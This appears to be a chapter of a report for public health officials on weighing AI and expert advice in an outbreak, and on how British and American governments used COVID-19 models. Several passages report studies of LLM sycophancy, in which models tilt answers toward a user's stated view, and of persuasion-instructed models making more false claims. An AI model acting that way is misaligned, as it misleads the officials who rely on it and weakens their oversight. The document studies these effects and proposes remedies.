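The objection is therefore a good reason to publish other forecasts alongside the consensus rather than abandon it. Staff can put the combined forecast on one line, the highest and lowest forecasts on the next, and the reason for the disagreement below. They can also ask the dissenter what observation would settle the disagreement and when it will be available. In the doubling-time dispute, another week of reliable hospital data would have helped a great deal.

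Dissent deserves more weight when the majority consists of similar advisers. If nine LLMs recommend closing the schools and an epidemiologist disagrees, the LLMs count as only about 1.6 independent advisers when their errors correlate at 0.6.

### Asking someone to attack the advice

If nobody disagrees, the officer can ask someone to argue the opposite case. It is better to choose someone who already has doubts, such as the head of the county's schools, and to ask for a written case before the meeting. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes earlier findings that people assigned to play devil's advocate can raise superficial objections and struggle to argue points they don't hold.

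An LLM can also criticise another LLM's advice. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming and logic problems. One LLM proposed an answer, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker LLM judged whether it was right. The critic clearly helped in three of the five combinations of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

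In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism without checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but county staff should probably treat each objection as another claim to check, as they did with the original advice.

One round of criticism was enough, because further rebuttals added no measurable benefit. The critic was also free to agree with the answer, which is worth copying because an LLM told to find faults will probably find some even in good advice.

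### Whether people judge better after an AI debate

In an AI debate, two LLMs argue for opposite answers and someone who knows less than they do decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific topics. About half began with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single LLM argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

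Groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when people judged the debate separately and then voted, with more confident people's votes counting for more. The gain is modest, since tossing a coin would give 50%. Discussing the debate with other people brought no further improvement.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on COVID-19 claims, such as whether cloth masks block less virus than surgical ones. The judges had either mainstream or sceptical views of the pandemic, and the LLM was GPT-4o. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

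Most worryingly, when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, about half of the people who had started with the right one changed their minds. Among those with mainstream views, about 60% did. The health officer is in much the same position, with one fluent recommendation and no opposing case.

Replacing the human judge with an LLM is riskier. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Forcing panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Researchers had given some copies a false belief and others a true one, and outnumbered copies switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models,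 outnumbered judges switched more often when they were wrong.

These experiments used questions with known answers, and one debater always defended the correct one. In the third week of an outbreak, both debaters may be wrong, and a debate can't supply evidence that neither has. For example, if the LLMs arguing for and against school closures both rely on influenza studies, neither may point out that children could spread the new virus differently.

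### Experts who haven't seen the answer

The epidemiologist is more likely to supply that evidence, and should work without seeing the LLM's recommendation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI's two best answers to questions it was unsure about. When the AI was wrong, 61% of them adopted its suggestion. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers showed less sign of being misled.

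The county's staff can therefore give the epidemiologist the dated hospital counts, the number of beds, the 2022 review and a list of options that includes keeping the schools open. They ask how much closing the schools would cut transmission, with a 95% interval, and write down the reply before revealing the LLM's figure. If the epidemiologist says 5% to 20%, the officer knows that the LLM's 30% is in dispute and that the case for closing on Monday depends on who is right. If the epidemiologist had seen the 30% first, they might have said 20% to 35%, and the officer would have mistaken that for independent support.

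## How confident wording affects the officials who read it

Suppose the epidemiologist replies in one line that closing the schools would cut transmission by 5% to 20%. The LLM's 30% comes with a page of fluent reasons. The county's health officer doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth, so he or she may decide which one to believe based on the wording.

The officer could make three mistakes. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Selective adherence is accepting advice only when it agrees with what the officer already wanted to do. A remedy for one mistake can make another worse. For example, a warning printed on every AI answer may lead the officer to reject the good answers too.

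### Longer answers seem more accurate

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how well readers can judge an LLM's answers. The researchers asked 301 people in the US to estimate the chance that each answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o was right. They also recorded the probability that each model had internally assigned to its answer, which chatbot users normally don't see.

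This hidden probability was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer a higher estimate only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The hidden probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

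On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly rated the answers too highly. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, which is probably worse than people expect from a chatbot. Newer models would do better on these questions, but the officer's question about a three-week-old virus is much harder.

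In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers trusted surer wording more. They also trusted short explanations more than none, and long ones most, but the extra text didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the models could explain the same answer in a sure or an unsure tone on request, tone alone is weak evidence of how reliable an answer is.

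### Persuasive answers contain more facts and more errors

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives officials a reason not to put extra trust in advice that is full of statistics. In the study, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 LLMs that had been instructed to change their mind on a political issue. Opinions moved by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale when the instructions told the LLM to use facts and evidence, and by 8.3 points when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

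The researchers checked the accuracy of the LLMs' claims, mostly with another LLM whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. People responded to the number of claims, and the models made more mistakes when they produced more of them. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

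The health officer's LLM has no instruction to persuade, unless the company selling it has added one, so the effect on the officer may be smaller. But the LLMs tested date from May 2025 or earlier, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has since been more persuasive than expert people.

Talking with the LLM also changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from it. This suggests that, as a precaution, staff could talk with the LLM and give the officer a printed answer to read, though the study did not test this.

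### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Research on officials began with simpler algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. People were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But those predictions came without a long explanation, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that an LLM's fluent explanations make its advice more credible.

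A newer experiment tested chatbot advice on people who do similar work to civil servants. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions about who qualifies for food stamps. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. The table gives the share of right answers on the 35 questions that appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers.

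| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help. Only four questions were easy, so the 30% figure is rough, but the pattern was the same at every level of difficulty.

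The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Those whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored 76% on the full test, about 20 points less than if they had copied its answers. Caseworkers' impressions of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (the correlation was 0.04). On average, they reported following about 70% of the suggestions, almost regardless of the chatbot's quality.

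The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, which made bad advice harder to catch than it would be at work. The county's staff can open the cited review and call the hospitals. But nobody can look up what a closure would achieve, so on that claim the officer is in the same position as the caseworkers.

### When overruling the AI makes decisions worse

Agencies often rely on a human reviewer to catch an AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a hospital will run out of beds next month. It gives each answer with 80% confidence and gets 80 right, so it is well calibrated. An official overrules it on 30 questions and feels 90% sure each time.

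| How often the official is right when overruling | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice rejected | Right decisions out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6 | 24 | 62 |
| 40% | 12 | 18 | 74 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 80 |
| 60% | 18 | 12 | 86 |

An official who can't tell good advice from bad will be right in only 20% of the cases where they overrule the AI, because that is how often the AI is wrong. Overruling improves decisions only if the official is right in more than half of those cases.

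People who overrule an LLM don't always improve on its answer. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues chose a different answer from the LLM's, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right 39% of the time on the same questions. The participants were members of the public without special knowledge, so an epidemiologist should do better on epidemics. An agency can check whether its own experts do better by recording each time they overrule an AI recommendation, and why, then scoring those decisions later like any other forecast.

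Several studies have found that people with an AI do worse than the AI alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 UK adults decided what to do in medical scenarios, such as whether to stay at home or call an ambulance. Those who used an LLM did noticeably worse than the LLM alone. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people and AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. In their own study, caseworkers did better with a chatbot than without one, but worse than a good chatbot alone.

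These studies show that an official's approval is weak evidence that AI advice is sound. That doesn't mean the county should let the LLM decide. The researchers could tell which adviser was better because in all of the studies somebody knew the right answers. In the third week of an outbreak, nobody knows whether the LLM or the epidemiologist is better at estimating the effect of closing schools.

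Training may reduce over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to it. The groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference. The study also concludes that over-reliance and under-reliance may need separate remedies.

None of these experiments asked public health officials to weigh advice in an outbreak. In interviews for *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, public health professionals said they feared being blamed, and even losing their licence, if an LLM's information caused harm. That fear could lead them to check an LLM's advice more carefully, or to reject good advice because nobody would blame them for ignoring a chatbot.

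### Accepting only the advice one already favoured

Selective adherence is harder to notice because the official can point to cases of both accepting and rejecting AI advice. In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human made no significant difference.

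Police officers in the Netherlands behaved similarly in a test of a mock crime-prediction system. *‘Just like I thought’* found that they trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. It is reassuring that the officers didn't follow the system blindly, but such a system can't correct officers' mistakes if they follow only the recommendations they already agree with.

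The same may be true of health advice. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested how people rate advice presented as coming from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. PsyPost reports that people trusted human nurses more, but that it mattered most whether the advice fitted their intuition. They were therefore using the plausibility check. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists selective adherence among the risks for civil servants who use AI to design policy, and says the subject needs more research.

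A health officer who already wants to close the schools will see the LLM's 30% as confirmation and the epidemiologist's 5% to 20% as excessive caution. An officer who wants to keep them open will probably read the same numbers the opposite way.

### LLMs that agree with the person asking

An LLM can make selective adherence worse by adapting its answer to what the official seems to want, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) reports a test of 106 models on 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers. The models could answer only yes or no. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better name, the models said yes 24 percentage points more often than without that sentence. The rate of yes answers rose in 105 of the 106 models.

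Many newer models agree less often with one kind of leading question, "Luna is the better choice, right?", than with a neutral question. But the same models' answers still shifted toward the user's preference when the user stated it outright. Almost all models also agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?".

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that three leading models showed little flattery or excessive agreement when people asked a question, much more when people stated an opinion, and more still when they sounded convinced. This seems to conflict with Parikh's result for "maybe?" and "right?", but Parikh counted yeses, while Dubois and colleagues had other LLMs grade whole replies for flattery and excessive agreement. In both studies, users can avoid the problem by asking a question without stating a view.

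It is less clear how much sycophancy distorts decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet on average the conversation moved people away from their leaning and made them slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further towards their leaning.

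This is probably because even a one-sided answer contained points people hadn't considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI more sycophantic, the benefit shrank. An official who has spent two weeks thinking about school closures may also learn less from the AI than someone who first saw the problem a minute ago.

More worryingly, Cheng (2025) reports that people who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and trusted that AI more. But as Conlon and Schwardmann note, that research compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to push back, so it can't show whether people would have judged better without any AI.

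### What "80% confident" is worth

The officer could ask the LLM how sure it is that a closure would keep the number of patients below 250, and it might answer 80%. The LLM writes that number as part of its answer, and chatbot users don't see its internal probabilities. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues recorded were informative, but too high on multiple-choice questions and somewhat too low on short-answer ones. Earlier research that they cite found the written numbers less accurate than the internal ones.

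This evidence comes from older models and from questions with known answers. A newer LLM may be well calibrated on medical exam questions and still overconfident about a new epidemic. Asking it to explain a figure of 80% won't tell officials whether it is overconfident, because an AI's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer.

Staff can check whether the LLM's probabilities are consistent with each other. In some new conversations, they ask for the chance of more than 250 patients, and in others, the chance of 250 or fewer. The two averages should add up to 100%, so if they are 70% and 55%, at least one of them is wrong.

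A track record is better evidence, but ten predictions are too few to judge by, as with prediction intervals. Until the county has a longer record, the officer should read "80% confident" as meaning only that the LLM recommends this.

### Presenting the advice differently

The officer can write down a judgement before reading the LLM's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, reports that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. In an experiment described in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast, saw numbers from two AI advisers and then revised it. Their first forecast made up about a third of the weight in the revised one. If the officer had written down 10% and then gave two thirds of the weight to the LLM's 30%, the final estimate would be about 23%, which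 is still above the top of the epidemiologist's range.

Writing down a judgement before seeing the AI's advice doesn't help people recognise bad advice, though. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading an LLM's comments. They changed what they prescribed for more than half of the patients, but on average the plans did not get significantly better. They followed the recommendations that physicians judged good only slightly more often than those judged bad. A written judgement is useful mainly because it shows how far the LLM changed an officer's view, and the officer can then ask what evidence justified the change.

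Staff can also put the numbers first and the explanation on a second page. The first line might read, "Cut in transmission: LLM 30%, from influenza; epidemiologist 5% to 20%; not checked for this virus." The evidence for this layout is indirect. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trusted an answer more when it came with an explanation, but were no better at judging whether it was correct. They also estimated that readers would judge answers more accurately if the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability. But they tested words such as "somewhat sure", not numbers, and the better-matched wording did not improve the answers readers chose themselves.

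Explanations that staff can easily check, such as a sum they can redo or a quoted sentence with its page number, are worth keeping on the first page, next to the figure. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make the answer easy to check. Gosciak and colleagues also suggest quoting the source, but had not yet tested whether this makes people more accurate. They note that general warnings about a chatbot's limits have had little proven benefit and may reduce trust in good advice.

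Another common suggestion, which adds only one sentence to the prompt, is to make the AI give the strongest reason against its own advice. There is little evidence that this helps. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which LLM search tools that offered opposing views did little to reduce people's bias. Debates between two LLMs have helped people judge better, but in those debates each side had its own LLM arguing for it throughout. An LLM that has just recommended closing the schools may produce a weak objection that makes the recommendation look stronger. The officer should ask for a reason that staff can check, such as a study in which a closure had little effect, and treat a vague reason as no answer.

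Asking the question neutrally is the best-supported remedy. Dubois and colleagues found that turning the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so a staff member who doesn't know the officer's view could do the same. The role given to the LLM also matters. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users on the topics tested 93% of the time when the prompt set up a casual chat between friends, 5% with a neutral prompt, and 2% when told to give an honest expert assessment.

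The wording of a question can make one answer more likely even when it states no preference. In Parikh's tests, models said yes 71% of the time to "Should I go with Luna?", 48% to "Is Luna the better choice?" and 31% when the question also named the alternative. "Should the county close its schools?" has the same form as the first question, so it probably also makes a yes more likely. The officer could instead have staff ask the LLM to compare closing for four weeks, closing for two weeks and staying open, changing the order of the options each time.

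The results also need neutral wording. OECD guidance for Italian officials notes that people avoid risks when they read about gains and take them when they read about losses, even if the options are the same. If the LLM estimates that a closure would reduce admissions from 400 to 300, the page should give both totals. "The closure prevents 100 admissions" and "300 people will be admitted despite the closure" are both accurate, but either alone could sway the officer's decision.

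## How governments used COVID-19 models

Advisers and officials select, redraw and explain a model's results before anyone makes a decision, and they can introduce mistakes of their own. The British and American governments left good records of this process during COVID-19, including cases where it worked well.

### The chart of 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, the UK government's most senior scientific and medical advisers, presented a chart on television in which deaths could pass 4,000 a day that winter. At the same briefing, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second lockdown for England. The BBC's *Covid* reports that the advisers had apparently used the same chart in the meetings where the lockdown was decided.

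The figure of 4,000 came from a model by Public Health England and Cambridge University, one of four on the chart. The projections were at least three weeks old, so anyone could compare their first few weeks with what had happened. Howdon and Heneghan (2020) made this comparison two days after the briefing in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*. They didn't have the data, so they used software to read the values off the chart image.

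| Model | Deaths projected for 1 November |
| --- | --- |
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 |
| Imperial College London | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) | 266 |
| Warwick | 234 |
| Actual average | Just over 200 |

The death estimates from the model behind the headline figure were already almost five times too high, while those from two other models were close. The advisers didn't show a newer version of the model, which gave a lower estimate. They could have found the error in minutes by comparing the chart with that week's deaths.

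ITV News' *Covid* (2020) reports that the government later corrected another mistake in the briefing, in two slides of shorter-term projections. The upper estimate for deaths fell from more than 1,500 a day to about the spring peak of 1,073, and the upper estimate for hospital admissions fell from almost 9,000 to just over 6,000.

The government published the sources for the slides three days late. The Office for Statistics Regulation also complained, in *why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, that nobody had shared the data and assumptions behind the "reasonable worst-case scenario" that Johnson mentioned. Humpherson, in *Transparency of data related to COVID-19*, asked governments to publish a model's results, methods and main assumptions when they refer to it in public. Vallance (2020), in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, replied that the Scientific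 Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's main source of expert advice, had already published over 400 documents. But having so many documents is little help to someone looking for the source of one chart.

None of this shows that the lockdown was a mistake. The statistician David Spiegelhalter called the affair "really unfortunate" but thought the situation justified "radical action". Even after the correction, the upper projection showed deaths returning to their spring peak by 8 December. The government could have made its case without the 4,000 figure, and using it made that case easier to criticise. The former prime minister Theresa May criticised the data and abstained when Parliament voted on the lockdown.

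### The Omicron scenarios

In December 2021, the Omicron variant was spreading quickly in England, and the government had introduced limited restrictions called Plan B. Modellers published scenarios for the coming wave, which many people read as forecasts. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (Keeling and Dyson, 2024) lists the results that SAGE saw. The table gives some of them. Severity is the risk that an infected person needs hospital care.

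| Model and SAGE meeting | Assumptions | Peak admissions a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warwick, 16 December | As severe as Delta, limited controls | 25,000 (17,000 to 43,000) |
| Warwick, 23 December | Half as severe, roughly Plan B | 13,600 (9,300 to 21,300) |
| LSHTM, 16 December | Pessimistic about immunity, no new controls | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| LSHTM, 16 December | Optimistic about immunity, no new controls | 1,500 to 3,700 |
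| Warwick, 16 December | A fifth as severe, strict controls | 1,500 (590 to 3,700) |

The government kept Plan B and did not impose a lockdown. In January, Michael Simmons pointed out in *The Spectator* that hospitals had admitted 1,698 patients the day before, whereas the scenarios had suggested a peak of 3,000 to 10,000 a day. The number of patients in hospital was already falling.

The critics had a point, because the Warwick scenario closest to the actual policy was far too high, and on 23 December LSHTM raised even its optimistic range to between 4,000 and 7,000. The modellers could reply that a scenario isn't a forecast and that some of their scenarios matched the real peak, but an official couldn't have known which of the many scenarios to believe.

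The UK's modelling committee, SPI-M-O (2021), also made a real forecast. On 15 December, it said admissions were highly likely to reach 1,000 to 2,000 a day by the end of the year. The January figure suggests this was about right. The forecast covered only two weeks, and many of the people who would be admitted had already caught the virus when it was made.

Predicting the peak was much harder, because early data show how fast a variant is growing but not how high the wave will go. Keeling and Dyson demonstrated this with an invented outbreak. They ran a simple model with the true growth rate and guessed values for the rest, such as the share of infected people who need hospital care. The typical projection of the peak was 2.3 times too high. With a better guess for that share, the typical projection was about half the true peak.

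They later estimated that Omicron carried about half Delta's risk of needing hospital care, as the 23 December scenario had assumed. That scenario went wrong largely because people became more cautious, and the warnings may have caused some of that caution. In all seven English regions, Omicron's growth advantage over Delta roughly halved around 13 December. Even when Keeling and Dyson refitted the model with complete data, most of its projections didn't match the peak until 11 January, around the time the wave was turning.

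Australian governments also wanted to know when their Omicron waves would peak, because so many people were off work that food supplies were failing and shoppers were panic buying. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, the forecasts consistently put the peak about two weeks too late.

### Leaving lockdown by data instead of dates

Modelling was more useful in the spring of 2021, when England was planning how to leave its third lockdown. *Chapter 5* explains that officials had at first asked modellers to predict the future but were asking better questions by then. The models showed that a wave of infections was very likely at some point as restrictions ended. Its size would depend on how well the vaccines worked and how quickly people went back to mixing, and nobody could know either in advance. SPI-M-O therefore advised the government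 to lift restrictions based on the data rather than on fixed dates.

The government planned four steps, five weeks apart, so that it could see some of the effect of one before taking the next. The modelling teams updated their projections along the way. Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, compared six sets of Warwick projections with what happened, and found large errors in the assumptions:

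- **Behaviour:** The early projections assumed that people would mix more as soon as the law allowed it, but most were slower to do so.
- **Variants:** The projections from March assumed that the Alpha variant would stay dominant. Delta, which was about 67% more transmissible, replaced it in May.

In the March projections, these errors largely cancelled out, and hospital admissions stayed within the 95% interval until late August. An official who looked only at admissions would have thought the model described the epidemic more accurately than it did.

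The plan's main advantage was that it could cope with such errors. In early June, the first estimates suggested that one vaccine dose gave 34% protection against Delta, compared with 60% against Alpha. The Warwick team advised that waiting would allow more vaccinations and more time to learn how well the vaccines worked. The government moved the last step from 21 June to 19 July. Protection turned out to be close to the team's optimistic assumption, so the team's default projection for the summer was too high. But the government had committed to a delay of only four weeks.

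The process was also slow. The teams used data up to Monday or Tuesday, the committees met on Wednesday and Thursday, the government announced its decision the following Monday, and the change took effect a week later. By then, the newest data were about 13 days old. If infections were doubling every week, they would have grown almost fourfold in that time.

Keeling and colleagues judged their own work by eye, without formal scores, and their wide intervals made it easier for the data to fall inside them. Still, the results don't fit the common charge that the models always exaggerated. Plus' *Shining a light on COVID modelling* reports that the politician Bob Seely accused modelling of driving lockdown and creating "a climate of manipulated fear". Keeling replied that the team's projections had been too low as often as too high.

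### The IHME model and the White House

In spring 2020, the White House's coronavirus task force cited projections from IHME, an institute at the University of Washington, when it told Americans how many people might die. The early IHME model fitted a curve to the deaths so far without modelling how the virus spread. Critics faulted the model for its comparison with China and Italy.

The curve also fell as steeply as it rose, which greatly affects the total number of deaths. If 30,000 people have died by the peak, a symmetrical curve implies a total of 60,000. If the decline takes three times as long as the rise, the total is 120,000. The deaths up to the peak are the same in both cases, so a good fit to them doesn't show which total is right.

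The model influenced local decisions too. A health director in North Carolina recalled that hospital chief executives had looked at it and lobbied the governor for a stay-at-home order. In Utah, the model predicted that hospitals would run out of room in early April, but they did not come under such pressure until much later. Local modellers attributed the error to weak comparisons with epidemics elsewhere and a lack of local detail.

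### Illinois and the students who didn't isolate

The University of Illinois tested every student twice a week, required masks and traced contacts because its modellers had calculated that these measures would be enough to prevent exponential growth. The weak assumption in their calculation was that students would isolate after testing positive.

A simple calculation shows why a few rule-breakers could matter so much. Suppose each infected student would normally infect three others, and testing finds 80% of infected students before they infect anyone. If 5% of those go to parties anyway and infect ten people each, the reproduction number (R) rises from 0.6 to 1:

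```
everyone isolates:  R = 0.2 × 3                    = 0.6
5% go to parties:   R = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 10  = 1.0
```

If more than 5% go, the outbreak grows. Nigel Goldenfeld, one of the modellers, told Quanta Magazine that the model was meant to show whether the plan could work, not to predict the number of cases on a given day. That fairly describes a scenario, but the university also needed to know how many students could break the rules before the plan failed.

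The frequent testing limited the damage from the wrong assumption. It revealed the outbreak within a week, and the university responded by suspending all non-essential activities.

### How Utah's modellers worked with officials

In Utah, modellers and officials stayed in contact from the start. *Coordinated Strategy for a Model-Based Decision Support Tool for Coronavirus Disease* (Meredith and colleagues, 2021) describes how modellers at the University of Utah sent health leaders a report on 23 March 2020 and met them the next day. The two groups agreed to expand testing quickly instead of relying on a strict lockdown.

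Several groups in the state had their own models, and the results often conflicted. From 8 April, the groups met weekly with state health officials, and the meetings revealed how much the groups' assumptions differed. The last two rows of the table below follow from the others.

| | University of Utah | Intermountain Healthcare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infected people who need hospital | 10% | 2.5% |
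| Average hospital stay | 11.5 days | 7 days |
| Hospital patients who need intensive care | 15% | 38% |
| Days in hospital per 1,000 infections | 1,150 | 175 |
| Intensive care patients per 1,000 infections | 15 | 9.5 |

Even if the groups had predicted the same number of infections, one would have projected a need for more than six times as many hospital beds as the other. An official who saw only the final figures might have thought the groups disagreed about the virus's spread. After the meetings began, the groups published weekly joint reports with their results side by side, and later added an average.

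Modellers also changed their models to answer officials' questions. When the state needed to know where patients would go after leaving hospital, the modellers added nursing homes, hospices and care at home.

By 22 June 2020, Utah had recorded 0.5 COVID-19 deaths per 10,000 people, compared with 3.7 nationally. Meredith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the modelling caused the lower death rate. They were also describing their own project, and their figures end before the larger waves of the following winter. The case is stronger evidence that regular meetings can expose hidden disagreements than that such meetings save lives.

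### What officials wanted from models

*Use of Modeling to Inform Decision Making in North Carolina* (Johnson, Biddell and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews conducted between October 2020 and February 2021 with 44 decision-makers, including health directors, sheriffs and school leaders. Only 19 discussed models in any depth. The interviewers didn't ask everyone about models directly, so the others may have used them too.

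Most of the 19 relied on models built elsewhere, and several depended on someone they trusted, such as the county health director, to explain the models. They used models to plan supplies, see when hospitals might fill up and prepare for the worst case. A few valued models as a "gut check" on what they already believed, which can easily become selective adherence, or following a model only when it agrees with them.

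*Supporting Health Department Decision Makers with Disease Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics* (Poulin and Taylor, 2024) reports on a 2023 survey by ASTHO, the association of state health agencies. Of the 28 states and territories that replied, 19 used disease forecasts in their decisions or communications. Almost all obtained forecasts from outside, and 11 produced their own. One agency had stopped forecasting because its forecasts were often inaccurate and had led to complaints. Another wanted to know how earlier forecasts had turned out, which a record of scores would show.

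Officials in the two studies and elsewhere often wanted things that the models couldn't provide:

| Officials wanted | Models could usually give |
| --- | --- |
| Figures for their own county | State or national figures, because local data were scarce and local counts small |
| The effect of each policy | Comparisons that depended on guesses about behaviour |
| The date and height of the peak | The growth rate, until the peak was close |
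| A single number, such as how many masks to order | A wide range |
| Effects on schooling, jobs and other illnesses | Nothing, if they modelled only infection |

One agency in the ASTHO survey said that comparing interventions was more practical than predicting the course of a disease. But these comparisons are the hardest claims to check. Another agency said it often discussed models internally but seldom used them to justify decisions in public, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the models influenced its decisions.

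The models' omission of economic and social harm was a serious gap. *Chapter 5* states that infection models cannot weigh illness against these harms, so somebody else has to estimate them. In the UK, this often didn't happen. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Heather Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that none of the four UK governments had looked seriously enough at how lockdown would affect society and the economy, including how closing schools would affect children.

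### "Following the science"

In its November 2025 report, the Inquiry found that SAGE had given high-quality advice very quickly. It was more critical of how the government had used the group, because ministers had limited the advice's usefulness by not clearly stating their objectives. Modellers couldn't tell whether ministers most wanted to prevent deaths, keep hospitals within capacity or keep children in school.

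Ministers also repeatedly said they were "following the science". Hallett said this gave the false impression that they were deciding solely on SAGE's advice, and that some experts suffered abuse and threats as a result. Vallance, by contrast, had written in November 2020 that the advice was "just one input into the decision-making process". The slogan also made it easier for ministers to avoid explaining their own judgements about costs and benefits.

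The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report made 19 recommendations. It proposed recruiting experts to SAGE openly and including representatives of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. These changes could bring in a wider range of views, but they wouldn't require ministers to state their objectives. The Inquiry listed the need for clear objectives separately, among its lessons for the next pandemic, and said it would monitor whether governments acted on its recommendations.

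### Trusting models too much, or acting too late

People have drawn two opposite lessons from this record. Some conclude that governments trusted models too much. An outdated chart helped justify a lockdown, a weak model influenced the White House, and many Omicron scenarios were several times too high. The models also counted infections and deaths but not lost schooling, so relying on them could lead governments to favour restrictions.

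Mostly, though, the Inquiry found that governments acted too late on clear warnings. It called February 2020 "a lost month" and concluded that the first lockdown should have started a week earlier, though its estimate that this would have meant 23,000 fewer deaths depends on a disputed model. It found that governments were late again that autumn. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October that it needed more restrictions, but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. In Northern Ireland, advisers recommended six weeks of restrictions, but the government chose four.

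The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thought that a short lockdown in late September or early October 2020 might have made England's November lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. If so, the government ignored sound warnings for weeks and then used a bad chart to justify the November lockdown.

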